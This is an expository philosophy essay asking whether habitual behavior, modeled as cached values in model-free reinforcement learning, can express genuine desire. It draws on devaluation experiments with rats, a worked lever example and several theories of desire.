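# Whether habitual, cached-value behavior can express genuine desire

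## Habits, cached values and planning

A habit is a disposition, acquired by repetition, to act in a certain way in familiar circumstances without deliberating. Brushing one's teeth, locking the front door and driving to work are usually habits. In their introduction to a journal issue on habitual action, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) cite William James's estimate that at least 99% of human activity is automatic and habitual. They add that habit would still pervade human life even if his estimate were off by half.

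A habit usually serves one of the person's purposes, but occasionally it outlives that purpose. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe someone who has moved house. This person can plan a new route home from work, but may turn toward the old address when talking to a friend or listening to the radio. They would much rather be at the new place. The turn still looks purposeful, because it comes at the correct intersection for the old address and would have taken them home a month earlier.

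When a person takes a familiar turn out of habit, do they want anything that the turn helps them achieve? As Haas writes in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to that field for philosophers of mind, philosophers use "desire" broadly for the kind of mental state that goes with wanting, motivation and action. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that only an agent that predicts and evaluates outcomes has desires, so purely habitual behavior expresses none. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can improve its behavior by interacting with its surroundings, provides the vocabulary to say exactly what a habit might leave out.

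### Reward, value and policy

A reinforcement learning agent in some situation, or state, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, for the outcome. Learning changes the agent in ways that tend to increase the reward it collects over time. A programmer writes the rule that assigns rewards to an artificial agent, but where animals' rewards come from remains in dispute. Haas assumes only that the brain somehow attaches rewards to what the animal senses, and that this happens below the level of the animal's thoughts and decisions. The rule that maps the agent's situation to an action is its policy. A policy can be as simple as a table with one entry per situation, or it can be a neural network, which engineers call a policy network.

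Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it still has a high value because it is a step toward drinking the coffee. The value of an action is usually written Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well from then on.

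There are two broad ways to arrive at such a number. A model-based agent works it out at the moment of choice. It has a model of its surroundings, made up of the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in situation s will lead to situation s′, and the reward R for each outcome. If rewards come only at the end of a task, the calculation is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow, "max" picks out the best action available there, and the value of a final outcome is simply its reward R. In words, the agent looks at each place the action might lead, asks how good that place would be if it acted well there, and weights the answer by how likely it is to get there. The possibilities branch at every step, which is why another name for the method is tree search. Since T and R sit in the model as separate items, a change to either one alters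 the value of every action that depends on it, as soon as the agent next does the calculation.

A model-free agent chooses without predicting outcomes. It stores a value for each action and corrects it after each experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the agent got (the reward plus the stored value of the situation it landed in) and the value it had stored for the action. If the action ends the task, there is no next situation and the bracket reduces to r − Q.

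The result is a cached value, a stored estimate of how much reward an action has led to in a given situation. Drummond and Niv stress that this estimate is kept without a record of which outcome produced it. Suppose one lever yields food worth 10, and another yields food worth 6 and water worth 4. Both levers end up with a cached value near 10. If the water then goes bad, a model-free agent can't subtract the 4, because it never stored the breakdown. It has to press the lever again to find out what the lever is now worth. But looking up a stored number, or reading it off a trained network, takes far less time and computation than planning, as Kool et al. (2018) note.

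Some model-free agents have an actor-critic design. The actor holds the policy, and the critic holds an estimate V(s) of how much reward to expect from each situation s. After every action, the critic computes the error r + V(s′) − V(s). A positive error means the result was better than estimated, so the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action in that situation and the critic raises V(s). A negative error has the opposite effects. The actor never receives the reward. It stores only tendencies to act, and the numbers that encode them do not represent amounts of anything. In a common version, only the differences between these numbers matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them does not change the agent's behavior, whereas adding 1,000 to every cached value would make every estimate badly wrong. The critic is needed only during learning, so an engineer can delete it afterward without changing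 how the actor chooses.

### Devaluation, and the match between habits and caching

As long as nothing changes, a well-trained planner and a well-trained model-free agent may behave identically. Psychologists had much earlier faced the same difficulty in telling how animals learn from their behavior. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. Either theory can explain why a rat presses a lever for food.

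Devaluation distinguishes habit from planning by making an outcome worthless to an agent and testing whether the agent still acts to get it. Experimenters train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they devalue the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them ill after eating. They then return the rats to the lever and compare how often they press it with how often rats whose food was not devalued do. No food arrives during this test, because the rats could then learn that pressing now brings something bad, and the count would no longer show what they had learned in training.

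The result depends on how much training the rats have had. After moderate training (Drummond and Niv mention four daily sessions), they press much less for spoiled food, but after extensive training (about fifteen sessions), they keep pressing. Psychologists call behavior goal-directed if it changes with the worth of the outcome, and habitual if it does not. This use of "habit" is narrower than the everyday one. Many things people do without thinking, after long repetition, would stop at once if they no longer served a purpose, so they would not be habits by the laboratory test.

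In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* used reinforcement learning to model goal-directed action as tree search and habit as caching. Tree search calculates an action's value from its specific outcome, so spoiling the outcome lowers the action's value. A cached value carries no information about the specific outcome, so spoiling the food away from the lever leaves it unchanged. The theory also explains why the amount of training matters. Daw and colleagues suppose that the brain runs both systems and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Tree search makes good use of limited experience, but each step it looks ahead adds some error. Caching needs a lot of experience because information about reward travels back through a chain of actions one step at a time,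 but once the values have settled, reading them off introduces hardly any error. Search should therefore control behavior early in training and caching later, particularly for actions some distance from the reward, and their simulations showed this pattern.

Rats seem to show the effect of distance from the reward within a single sequence of actions. In an experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested full, they still pressed the lever but were much less inclined to pull the chain. The same rat can act out of habit at one moment and for the sake of the outcome at the next, so it would be a mistake to sort whole animals into planners and creatures of habit. In Daw and colleagues' theory, the habitual and planning systems both approximate the same ideal choice, and each does better in some conditions, so the habitual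 system isn't irrational. Matching habits with cached values and outcome-directed action with planning has become standard, although Miller, Ludvig and colleagues think the match needs modification, in part because habits may not involve stored values at all.

### Three agents at a lever

An example with three agents shows the differences precisely. Each agent can press a lever, which yields food worth 10, or groom itself, which is worth 2. All three have learned to press the lever.

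The planner stores two facts about pressing: that it produces food, and that food is worth 10. It compares 10 with 2 and presses.

The cached-value learner stores one number for each action. Grooming has a value of 2 and pressing starts at 0, so a learner that always chose the higher value would never press the lever. The first press therefore has to come from trial and error. Because each press ends the task, the update with a learning rate of 0.5 is Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q). The first press raises the value of pressing from 0 to 5, which is already higher than grooming's, and three more raise it to 9.375.

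The frozen policy is what remains when training stops for good. It is a rule to press whenever the lever is present, and nothing that happens afterward changes the rule.

Now someone makes the food worthless while the planner is away from the lever. The planner's entry for food drops from 10 to 0. When it next faces the lever, it compares 0 with 2 and grooms, without needing to press again first.

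The cached-value learner may also have registered that the food is bad. It could even refuse the food if someone put it in front of it. But the number that governs pressing changes only after a press, and there has been no press, so it still stands at 9.375. The learner goes back to the lever:

| Press | Reward | Cached value of pressing afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.75 |
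| 4 | 10 | 9.375 |
| *Food becomes worthless* | | 9.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.69 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.34 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.17 |

After three useless presses the value of pressing has fallen below 2, and the learner grooms. The number of presses depends on the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, it would take fifteen presses to get from 9.375 to below 2. The value also falls more slowly when the task has more steps. If the agent has to press the lever and then fetch the food from a tray, its first press after the change doesn't lower the value of pressing, because the update for that press uses the stored value of going to the tray, which is still high.

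The frozen policy never stops. It presses for worthless food as regularly as it pressed for good food.

The example also shows why experimenters need the comparison group. With no food delivered, the cached-value learner receives 0 for each press whether or not the food has been spoiled, so it gives up after three presses in both cases. The planner grooms at once if the food has been spoiled, and otherwise presses until it learns that the lever no longer works. Because only the planner's pressing depends on the food's current value, a devaluation test can identify the planner but can't distinguish a cached-value learner from a frozen policy. To distinguish those two, experimenters have to keep watching to see whether the pressing eventually stops with experience.

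### What it could mean for a habit to express a desire

The claim that a habit expresses a desire can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may neither support nor weaken the others.

In the weakest sense, a habit expresses desire because a past desire formed it. The walker took the old route hundreds of times because they wanted to get home, and the repetition left a disposition. Neal, Wood and colleagues argue in *The pull of the past* (2011) that habits usually form when people repeat actions that get them what they want, and that once formed they run with little influence from motives. They tested the second claim by giving 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either fresh or seven days old, to eat during film trailers. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale. People with a strong habit ate roughly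 63 percent of the box either way, although they too disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, watching music videos instead of trailers, people with the same strong habit ate about 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

The result is suggestive but a little fragile. The statistical model put strong-habit eaters in the cinema about 10 points lower for stale popcorn, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the explanation. Across the whole study, people who liked their popcorn more ate more of it, with no sign that a strong habit weakened the connection. Even if the finding holds, a habit's origin in desire shows little about whether it expresses desire now. A path across a lawn exists because people wanted to get to the other side, but the path itself has no desires. The behavior of all three agents at the lever, including the frozen policy, could have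 originated in desire, provided there was a desire for food during training.

A stronger claim is that the habit carries out a desire the agent has now. A driver who wants to get home, and makes each turn without thinking, seems to be doing what they want by habit. Bermúdez and Felletti report a similar view held by the philosopher Santiago Amaya, on which a habitual action is a way of doing something else the agent intends to do. They doubt that this covers every case, since familiar surroundings can set off a habit when the agent has no such intention. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, rejects the older view that habits oppose goals, and treats habits as one way people reach long-term goals. This is compatible with the popcorn result, since a person may want a habit of exercising because it will get them to exercise on a cold morning even when they don't want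 to.

The walker who turns toward the old address is a problem for this claim. They want to get home, and that desire may well have started them walking, but the turn defeats it. A habitual action that defeats what the agent is then trying to do is a slip, and it cannot express the desire it defeats. Likewise, if the agent no longer wants the food once it is worthless, pressing the lever does not carry out a desire for it.

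The remaining claim is that the habit is itself a desire and doesn't depend on another one. Haas defends a theory on which to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought, and a cached value looks like such an attribution. The philosopher Bill Pollard comes close to this position when he argues that habitual actions have a purposiveness of their own, acquired through repetition, though Bermúdez and Felletti object that he does not explain what it consists in. Having a purpose may also not be enough for having a desire, since even a thermostat has a purpose.

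Anyone who makes this claim about the lever has to say what the desire is for. If it is for the food, it is odd that the desire stays the same once the food is worthless to the agent. If it is for pressing, the persistence is easy to explain, but then the agent never wanted the food, even when pressing brought a good meal. The cached-value learner has a number, 9.375 against 2, that might be taken as the strength of a desire. The frozen policy has no such number, and it counts as wanting something only if a disposition to press is enough by itself.

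## The argument that only planners want things

People who deny that habits express desire usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. An action expresses a desire for an outcome only if the agent acts because it values that outcome and has an instrumental belief, which is a belief that the action will bring the outcome about.
2. An agent that acts on cached values chooses without representing any outcome, so its choice comes neither from valuing an outcome nor from an instrumental belief.
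3. Therefore, an action chosen for its cached value expresses no desire for an outcome.

The conclusion covers only desires for outcomes, such as getting food. The cached-value learner might still want to press for its own sake, as some people want to hum, and theories of desire differ on whether it does.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, since neither a cached value nor a frozen policy includes any record of outcomes. It concerns only the process that produces the choice, not what the agent may register elsewhere. It doesn't apply to every network trained without a model, since some may have learned to predict outcomes anyway. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 1.

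### Why a desire might need an outcome

One reason to accept premise 1 is that desires rationalize actions, meaning they help show what made an action sensible to the agent. In a discussion of the philosopher Fred Dretske, Lockery and Stich describe a man who gets up and walks from his living room into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. If he had believed there was nothing to drink in the kitchen, he would have stayed where he was or looked elsewhere. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the general point that beliefs and desires help explain behavior only in combination.

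The cached-value learner presses because its stored value for pressing, 9.375, is higher than its stored value for grooming, 2. That explains what caused the pressing, but it is less clear that it shows why pressing was sensible. A record of success does count in favor of an action. A patient who takes a pill on a trusted doctor's advice, without knowing what the pill does, acts sensibly, but this case fits premise 1 because the patient wants to get well and believes the pill will help. Nothing in the learner's choice corresponds to getting well. Its stored values rank pressing above grooming but contain no information about what pressing is good for.

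Desires also have definite objects. The man in the living room wants a drink, and people can even want things that don't exist. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, gives the example of wanting to ride a unicorn. One way to find out what a person wants is to see which substitutes they would accept. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, someone who drinks a beer after work to get drunk would accept another equally intoxicating drink, whereas habitual beer drinking depends more on the setting.

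The agents at the lever differ in the same way. Suppose they watch another animal get the same food by pressing a second lever, and then the first lever disappears. The planner can add to its model that the second lever produces food, which is worth 10, so it presses that one. The cached-value learner has never pressed the second lever and has no stored value above 0 for it, so it grooms.

The third reason is that a desire responds at once when its object loses its value. Someone going to the fridge for milk will turn back if they remember that it is sour, without having to taste it again. Of the three agents at the lever, only the planner responds this way, which counts against the claim that the others' pressing expresses a desire for food.

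### Heyes and Dickinson's test

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a rule for animal research that they proposed in 1990. Under this rule, scientists should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action comes from an instrumental belief and a desire that interact rationally. An experimenter therefore tries to change what the animal believes about the action's effects, or how much it wants the result, and checks whether the action changes to match. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected to the rule and to Heyes and Dickinson's interpretation of particular experiments.

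One of these disagreements is about omission schedules, in which a particular action cancels the reward. Chicks will keep approaching a food bowl even when doing so usually prevents them from getting the food. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching works, because they got food often enough (about 30 percent of the time) to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a single pigeon that had come to peck at a small visual signal that always preceded food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, so the signal was again followed by food, and the pecking came back. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Each time, the pecking revived because food arrived when the bird had not pecked, which should have weakened any belief that pecking produces food.

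The reply succeeds against Allen and Bekoff, but it doesn't support the case against cached values. A cached-value learner in the pigeon's place would store one value for pecking and another for holding back. Only holding back ever leads to a reward, so after some trial and error the learner would hold back. It would pass this test without any instrumental belief, so the case against cached values has to rest on experiments that change what the animal wants.

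Those experiments have a pitfall, which Heyes and Dickinson point out themselves. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that shifting rats from hunger to thirst changes what they do to get sugar solution, but only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. A rat apparently has to learn what the solution is worth to it in that state. A researcher who saw no change in rats without that experience might mistakenly conclude that no desire lay behind their behavior.

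So a desire doesn't always respond "at once" to a change in its object's worth, because the rat first has to discover the change. After that, a rat that desires the solution doesn't need to press the lever again before its pressing changes, whereas a cached-value learner does.

Allen and Bekoff also objected more generally that no experiment can settle whether an animal has a certain belief or desire, because a researcher can always save the hypothesis by changing a background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and claim only that their criteria are useful in practice. They worry more about attributing mental states too freely, since people readily see beliefs and desires in cats and dogs, and even in sunflowers that turn toward the light. Heyes and Dickinson think nobody can credibly treat such states as real without specifying when it would be wrong to attribute them.

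Their rule is weaker than premise 1, because it concerns when there is enough evidence to attribute a desire, while premise 1 concerns what it takes for an action to express one. A habit that fails their test might still express a desire that the experimenters had failed to manipulate. Allen's *Intentionality* gives a reason for not turning such a test into a definition. Before chemists understood atoms, they identified gold by properties such as color, density and hardness. Those were good enough for sorting samples, but defining gold by them would have been premature. Devaluation may likewise be a good way to sort behavior without showing what desire is. The comparison is fair, but it only postpones that question. Chemists eventually found out what samples of gold have in common, and anyone who thinks that habits belong with desires needs to say what they share.

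Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an action that fails the test might still reveal a state with content, such as a predator's "search image" of its prey or a bee's "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then distinguish such an action from one caused by a state with no content. They say that showing how well the action suits the animal's life doesn't help, because evolution can make a mindless reaction look rational in its natural setting. An observer can tell such a reaction from a rational action only when circumstances change. Training can likewise make a habit look sensible as long as conditions stay the same.

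### Agents without reasons

Several philosophers credit habitual behavior with more than the argument does, but still rank it below planning. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He holds that only those that search ahead with a model of their environment act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favor of their actions and act on those facts. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argued that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from correct answers, are not agents at all. On his view of reinforcement learners, the cached-value learner is an agent when it presses the lever, but it doesn't press it for a reason. Someone who accepts premise 1 can agree with this if an agent can act without wanting any outcome.

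Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* is harder to reconcile with premise 1. Dung writes that habitual control still manifests preferences between states of the world, although only goal-directed control is directly sensitive to the value of those states. Dung uses a deliberately low standard for having a preference, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if it seeks certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them, so that attributing the goal helps to predict or understand what the system does. Bacteria meet this standard, but pocket calculators do not.

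Some people who study AI safety judge goals in a similar way. The online post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* asks whether only model-based learners pursue goals. One commenter replies that strong game-playing programs trained without a model, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, also seem fairly goal-directed. The post borrows an example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically, one by working out the best move and the other by looking it up in a table. If goals depend only on behavior, the two programs have the same goal.

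This low standard conflicts with premise 1 only if meeting it is enough for desire. It also supports the case for habitual desire less than it first appears to. While the food is good, attributing a desire for food predicts what all three agents do at the lever. Once the food is worthless, the cached-value learner may press the lever and then refuse to eat. Neither a desire for food nor an aversion to it predicts both actions, so attributing a desire for food is useful only while conditions stay close to those of training.

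Dung also thinks that Butlin's standard for acting for reasons is too low. Searching ahead with a model is just goal-directed control, and Dung suggests that acting for reasons may also require being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. The planner at the lever can't do that. This is a problem for anyone who defends premise 1 by saying that desires rationalize actions. If an explanation rationalizes an action only when the agent can reflect on its reasons, then neither the planner's pressing nor the learner's can be rationalized. That defense works only if "the agent's point of view" means no more than what the agent represents and values.

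*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the strictest view. It identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to model counterfactual outcomes, that is, to represent what would happen if one took a given action. By this definition, the cached-value learner and the frozen policy aren't even minimal agents. But the definition isn't independent evidence for premise 1, because someone who thinks that habits express desires will reject both for the same reason.

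### Acting with a purpose but without a reason in mind

Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, argues that people often act with a purpose without thinking about their reasons. For example, someone sees that the last bus is about to leave and starts running. They may be unable to say whether they were trying to reach the bus before it left or hoping the driver would see them and wait, but the running clearly had a purpose. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective" and distinguishes them from actions done because the agent is aware of reasons for them.

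Butterfill thinks that actions done for reasons and unreflective actions need different explanations. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up, and one of his reasons is that she likes lilies. There may be other things to be said for buying lilies, so we need to explain why this counts as his reason. One answer is that he acts on a state of mind whose content is that Sarah likes lilies. Another is that buying lilies normally achieves his purpose only if the person likes lilies. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's version of this second answer appeals to why similar actions succeeded in the past. Butterfill uses the first answer for actions done for reasons and the second for unreflective ones.

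Past success seems to explain habits well. The walker turns toward the old address because that turn used to get them home. If that history is enough to give the turn a purpose, premise 1 looks too demanding.

Butterfill himself does not draw this conclusion. He groups learned responses to stimuli with reflexes, and denies that either is purposive. Even his explanation of unreflective action starts from something the agent intends, such as cheering Sarah up. The action's history helps to determine the agent's reasons, but it doesn't give the action its purpose. He also adopts a standard account on which a purposive agent's goal could lead to any of several actions and normally leads to the most suitable one. The cached-value learner does not fit this account, because it grooms when it could press a second lever for the same food.

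A defender of habits could go further than Butterfill and argue that past success also gives a habit its purpose. But the same argument would then be hard to reject for plants. Allen mentions that acacia trees respond to browsing antelope by making their leaves more poisonous and releasing a gas that causes trees up to 50 yards downwind to do the same. Past success explains these reactions too, and few people would say that the trees want anything. A habit differs from the acacia's reactions because it formed through the individual's own successes, but this connects it only to something the individual wanted in the past, not to anything it wants now.

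*From Freedom From to Freedom To* calls some habitual actions purposive. Its example is Mary, who unknowingly shifts position to be more comfortable. But she would presumably stop if shifting no longer made her comfortable. If so, her behavior depends on its outcome, and it is a habit only in the everyday sense.

Another of Butterfill's examples is a bigger problem for premise 1. A man who wants to impress his passenger overtakes recklessly, knowing that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose and seems to express his desire to impress her, yet he doesn't believe it will work. Premise 1 therefore seems too strong in requiring an instrumental belief every time. The argument can still work if we require instead that an action expressing a desire for an outcome come from valuing that outcome. The reckless driver meets this condition, but the cached-value learner still doesn't,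 because no represented outcome plays any part in its choice.

Butterfill's main evidence that an animal can act purposively without thinking about reasons comes from Dickinson and Balleine's work on rats, which he describes in simplified form. A rat that has pressed a lever for sugar solution develops an aversion to the solution through illness, and doesn't encounter it again until it is back at the lever. At first the rat presses as hard as one that still likes the solution. Once the lever delivers some, the rat avoids it and stops pressing. Butterfill argues that association can't easily explain this, because the aversion began with the illness and should have reduced the rat's pressing from the start. He concludes that the rat wanted the solution until it discovered its own aversion.

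The simplified experiment doesn't rule out a cached-value learner, though. Suppose the now disgusting solution counts as a reward of −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first press changes the value of pressing from 9.375 to 9.375 + 0.5(−10 − 9.375), or about −0.3. The learner then stops, just as the rat did. It would be better evidence for a desire if the rat met the solution again somewhere else and then pressed less as soon as it returned to the lever, before pressing had brought it anything.

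### Planners that stop early

Another objection is that planning itself can rely on cached values. Looking ahead takes time, so planners often have to stop before they reach the final outcome. They then need an estimate of what the remaining steps are worth, and a cached value can provide it. If a choice that depends on cached values expresses no desire, then much ordinary planning expresses none either.

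Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, found evidence that people plan in this way. They call the strategy "plan-until-habit". When rewards come only at the end of a task, an agent that looks one step ahead calculates

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q_cached(s′, a′).

This is the planner's formula from before, except that the agent looks up the value of each next situation instead of calculating it.

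Thirty students played a three-stage game. They first chose between two images, each of which led to one second-stage situation 70 percent of the time and to another 30 percent of the time. There they chose again, with the same odds, and arrived at one of four final images. Only one of the four held a point at any time, and the point moved after about five rounds on average. Half the students had two seconds for each response, and the rest had 0.7 seconds.

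The strategies make different predictions about whether a student who has just won a point will repeat their opening choice:

| First and second transitions | Full planning | One step of planning, then cached values | Cached values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

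A full planner heads for the final image that held the point. A one-step planner heads for the second-stage situation it passed through, ignoring what came afterward. An agent that uses only cached values repeats whatever actions just earned it a point.

A mixture of full planning and one-step planning best fitted the students' opening choices, and neither group seemed to rely on cached values alone. The hurried group showed less full planning, and showed more one-step planning after winning a point but not after missing one. Each group had only 15 students, but the evidence that cached values entered into the planning doesn't depend only on comparing the groups. No opening choice earned a point directly, so a student who looked only one step ahead, without using any cached value, would have had no preference between the two images.

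The experiment does not show that cached values are desires. The students had been told that they would earn between £7 and £30 depending on their points, so they had a reason to want points whatever values they had cached. Keramati and colleagues describe cached values as proxies for later consequences, so the experiment shows at most that people can use these proxies to get what they want.

An agent with no such further desire is a harder case. Suppose food arrives in a tray, and an agent at the lever looks ahead only as far as the tray and gives it a cached value. If the food becomes worthless, the agent keeps pressing, because the tray's cached value hasn't changed. But if it learns that the lever no longer gives access to the tray, it stops at once. By premise 1, its pressing expresses a desire to reach the tray and no desire for food. People can similarly want money without having anything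 in mind to buy, though the agent's desire sounds odd because the tray matters only for the food.

This agent values an outcome by attaching a cached value to a situation it predicts. The argument is therefore sound only against actions that an agent chooses by cached value without predicting anything, and whether the argument applies can differ between outcomes of a single action.

Habits and planning can combine in other ways too. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) tests a theory in which a goal-directed process can select a whole sequence of habitual actions. Here a desire clearly uses habits, as the driver's desire to get home does. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) considers the reverse arrangement, in which habit selects a goal and planning works out how to reach it. Keramati and colleagues point out that this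 arrangement can't explain their results, because a student who habitually returned to the same goal would repeat the opening choice after every win.

Even so, a habit of pursuing a certain goal is a better candidate for a desire than the lever-presser's habit, because it has a definite object and leads the agent to look for means and accept substitutes for them. Yet if the goal lost its worth, the agent might keep pursuing it until experience weakened the habit. A habit can therefore have a definite object without responding promptly to that object's worth. Both features seemed to support premise 1, so anyone who defends the premise has to decide whether a desire needs both.

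## How theories of desire classify cached values

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so they also disagree about whether it needs a definite object and has to respond promptly when that object loses its worth. In the lever example, their definitions give the most clearly different results just after someone has made the food worthless, before any agent has pressed again. The planner is about to groom, while the frozen policy and the cached-value learner are about to press. The learner's value for pressing is still 9.375, and we assume it would refuse the food if offered. For each agent, we can ask whether it wants food and whether it wants to press.

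### Desires as dispositions to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory defines desire by action. In its simplest version, to desire p is to be "disposed to act so as to bring about p", where p is a state of affairs such as eating some food. The theory refers to dispositions rather than actual attempts because someone can crave a mango without trying to get one, if going to the shop is too much trouble.

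By this definition, all three agents want food while the food is good. Just after devaluation, the planner no longer wants it, but the other two still do because they are disposed to press and pressing still brings food. The definition also implies that they want whatever else pressing brings about, such as a click from the lever. The encyclopedia illustrates the same fault with a woman who tends to stutter and would therefore count as wanting to stutter. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* gives the example of Phong, who tends to leave the refrigerator door open when he is hungry and reaching for a snack. He behaves like someone who wants the door open, but he is annoyed when he finds hours later that the milk has gone bad.

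Michael Smith and others therefore include beliefs in the definition, so that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about. The planner fits this definition well because it believes that pressing produces food, and it would switch to a second lever if it came to believe the same about that one. The cached-value learner and the frozen policy have no beliefs about what pressing produces, so they don't qualify. Anyone who defines desire this way has already accepted most of premise 1.

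The learner doesn't seem to want to press in Smith's sense, even though it needs no belief about how to do that. Suppose someone puts a box in front of the lever. An agent that wanted to press would push the box aside if it believed that this would let it reach the lever. The learner has no cached value for pushing boxes, so it grooms instead. It might learn to push the box by trial and error, but pushing would then be one more action with a cached value.

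Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes Stalnaker's definition, on which someone desires P if they are inclined to do things that would tend to lead to P if all their beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants coffee and wrongly thinks there is some in the jar will open the jar, which would get them coffee if they were right.

This definition needs beliefs to determine what a desire is for, and the learner has none about what pressing the lever does. We could say it wants food by supplying the belief that the lever gives food, but we could equally supply the belief that it gives water and conclude that it wants water. An experimenter can find out which the planner wants by showing it a second lever that gives only food and a third that gives only water. The learner has no stored value for either new lever, so its choices between them don't show which it wants.

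The blogger at first thought Stalnaker's definition was right, but then came across an objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie. Oddie imagines a demon that plants a chip in a man's brain, which makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. The man satisfies the definition, yet he doesn't seem to want radios to be on. The frozen policy resembles him, except that it has no beliefs. Someone who thinks that habits express desires must therefore point to more than a disposition to act. They could appeal to the habit's history, since pressing became a habit because it was rewarded, whereas a demon installed the man's disposition.

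It also matters how many circumstances the disposition has to cover. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Millie, who wants some milk with her cookie. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she isn't disposed to drink it. They argue that she still wants milk as well as fresh milk, much as someone who lives in the Marais also lives in Paris. They conclude that a disposition based on a desire may cover only some of the ways the desired thing could come about.

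This seems to support the claim that the learner has a desire, since it may want food only from this lever, as a hiker may want to reach a summit only on foot. If so, its failure to use a second lever doesn't show that it has no desire for food. But Millie wants fresh milk in particular and would presumably take it from a shop or a neighbor, whereas the learner has only one way of getting food and works just as hard for bad food as for good. Even the hiker would stay home if they cared only about the view from the summit and fog had hidden it. A narrow disposition can still express a desire, but it is hard to see how a disposition to get something expresses a desire for it if the disposition stays the same when the thing is no longer worth having.

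### Desires as the best prediction

On Dennett's approach, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires best predict what it does, regardless of the mechanism inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls theories like this interpretationist and gives Donald Davidson as its example. On such theories, an interpreter follows general principles, such as treating the agent's means as consistent with its ends.

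After devaluation, a desire for food no longer predicts what the learner does. A desire to press fits both the pressing and the refusal to eat, but it doesn't predict that the learner will groom after three useless presses. Saying that the learner wants to press as long as pressing has recently been rewarded only restates the learning rule. For the frozen policy, a desire to press predicts every action, but so does the rule "press whenever the lever is present", which doesn't mention desire.

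The main difficulty for this approach is that its verdicts depend on which circumstances the predictions have to cover. If they only have to cover ordinary feeding, all three agents want food. If they also have to cover a devaluation test, the learner didn't want food even before the food was devalued, because an observer who assumed that it did would have wrongly predicted its behavior in the test. The agents' behavior before the test can't show which range of circumstances is right.

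A person's slip is easier to interpret because an observer can compare it with the person's other actions. The walker who turned toward the old address has spent weeks going to the new one, and turns back on noticing the mistake. An observer who attributes a desire to get home, and treats the turn as a slip, will predict far more of the walker's behavior than one who attributes a desire to visit the old address. The learner has few other actions to compare, so an observer can't easily tell whether its pressing is a mistake.

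### Desires as receptivity to an outcome

The history of a behavior is central to Fred Dretske's account of desire. He treats a desire as a receptivity to some outcome, meaning that the outcome strengthens the behavior that led to it. Food strengthens lever pressing in a hungry rat but has little such effect in a full one. The hungry rat's receptivity to food is a desire for food, and it explains why the rat learned to press. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dretske did not develop this into a complete theory of desire.

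Dretske's conditions for belief are also easy to meet, as Butlin illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When the bird sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so the state comes to cause pecking, in part because it occurs when red pellets are present. For Dretske, the state then amounts to a belief that there is a red pellet in front of the bird. The bird doesn't need any belief about what pecking will bring, so a habit can come from a belief and a desire without the instrumental belief that premise 1 requires.

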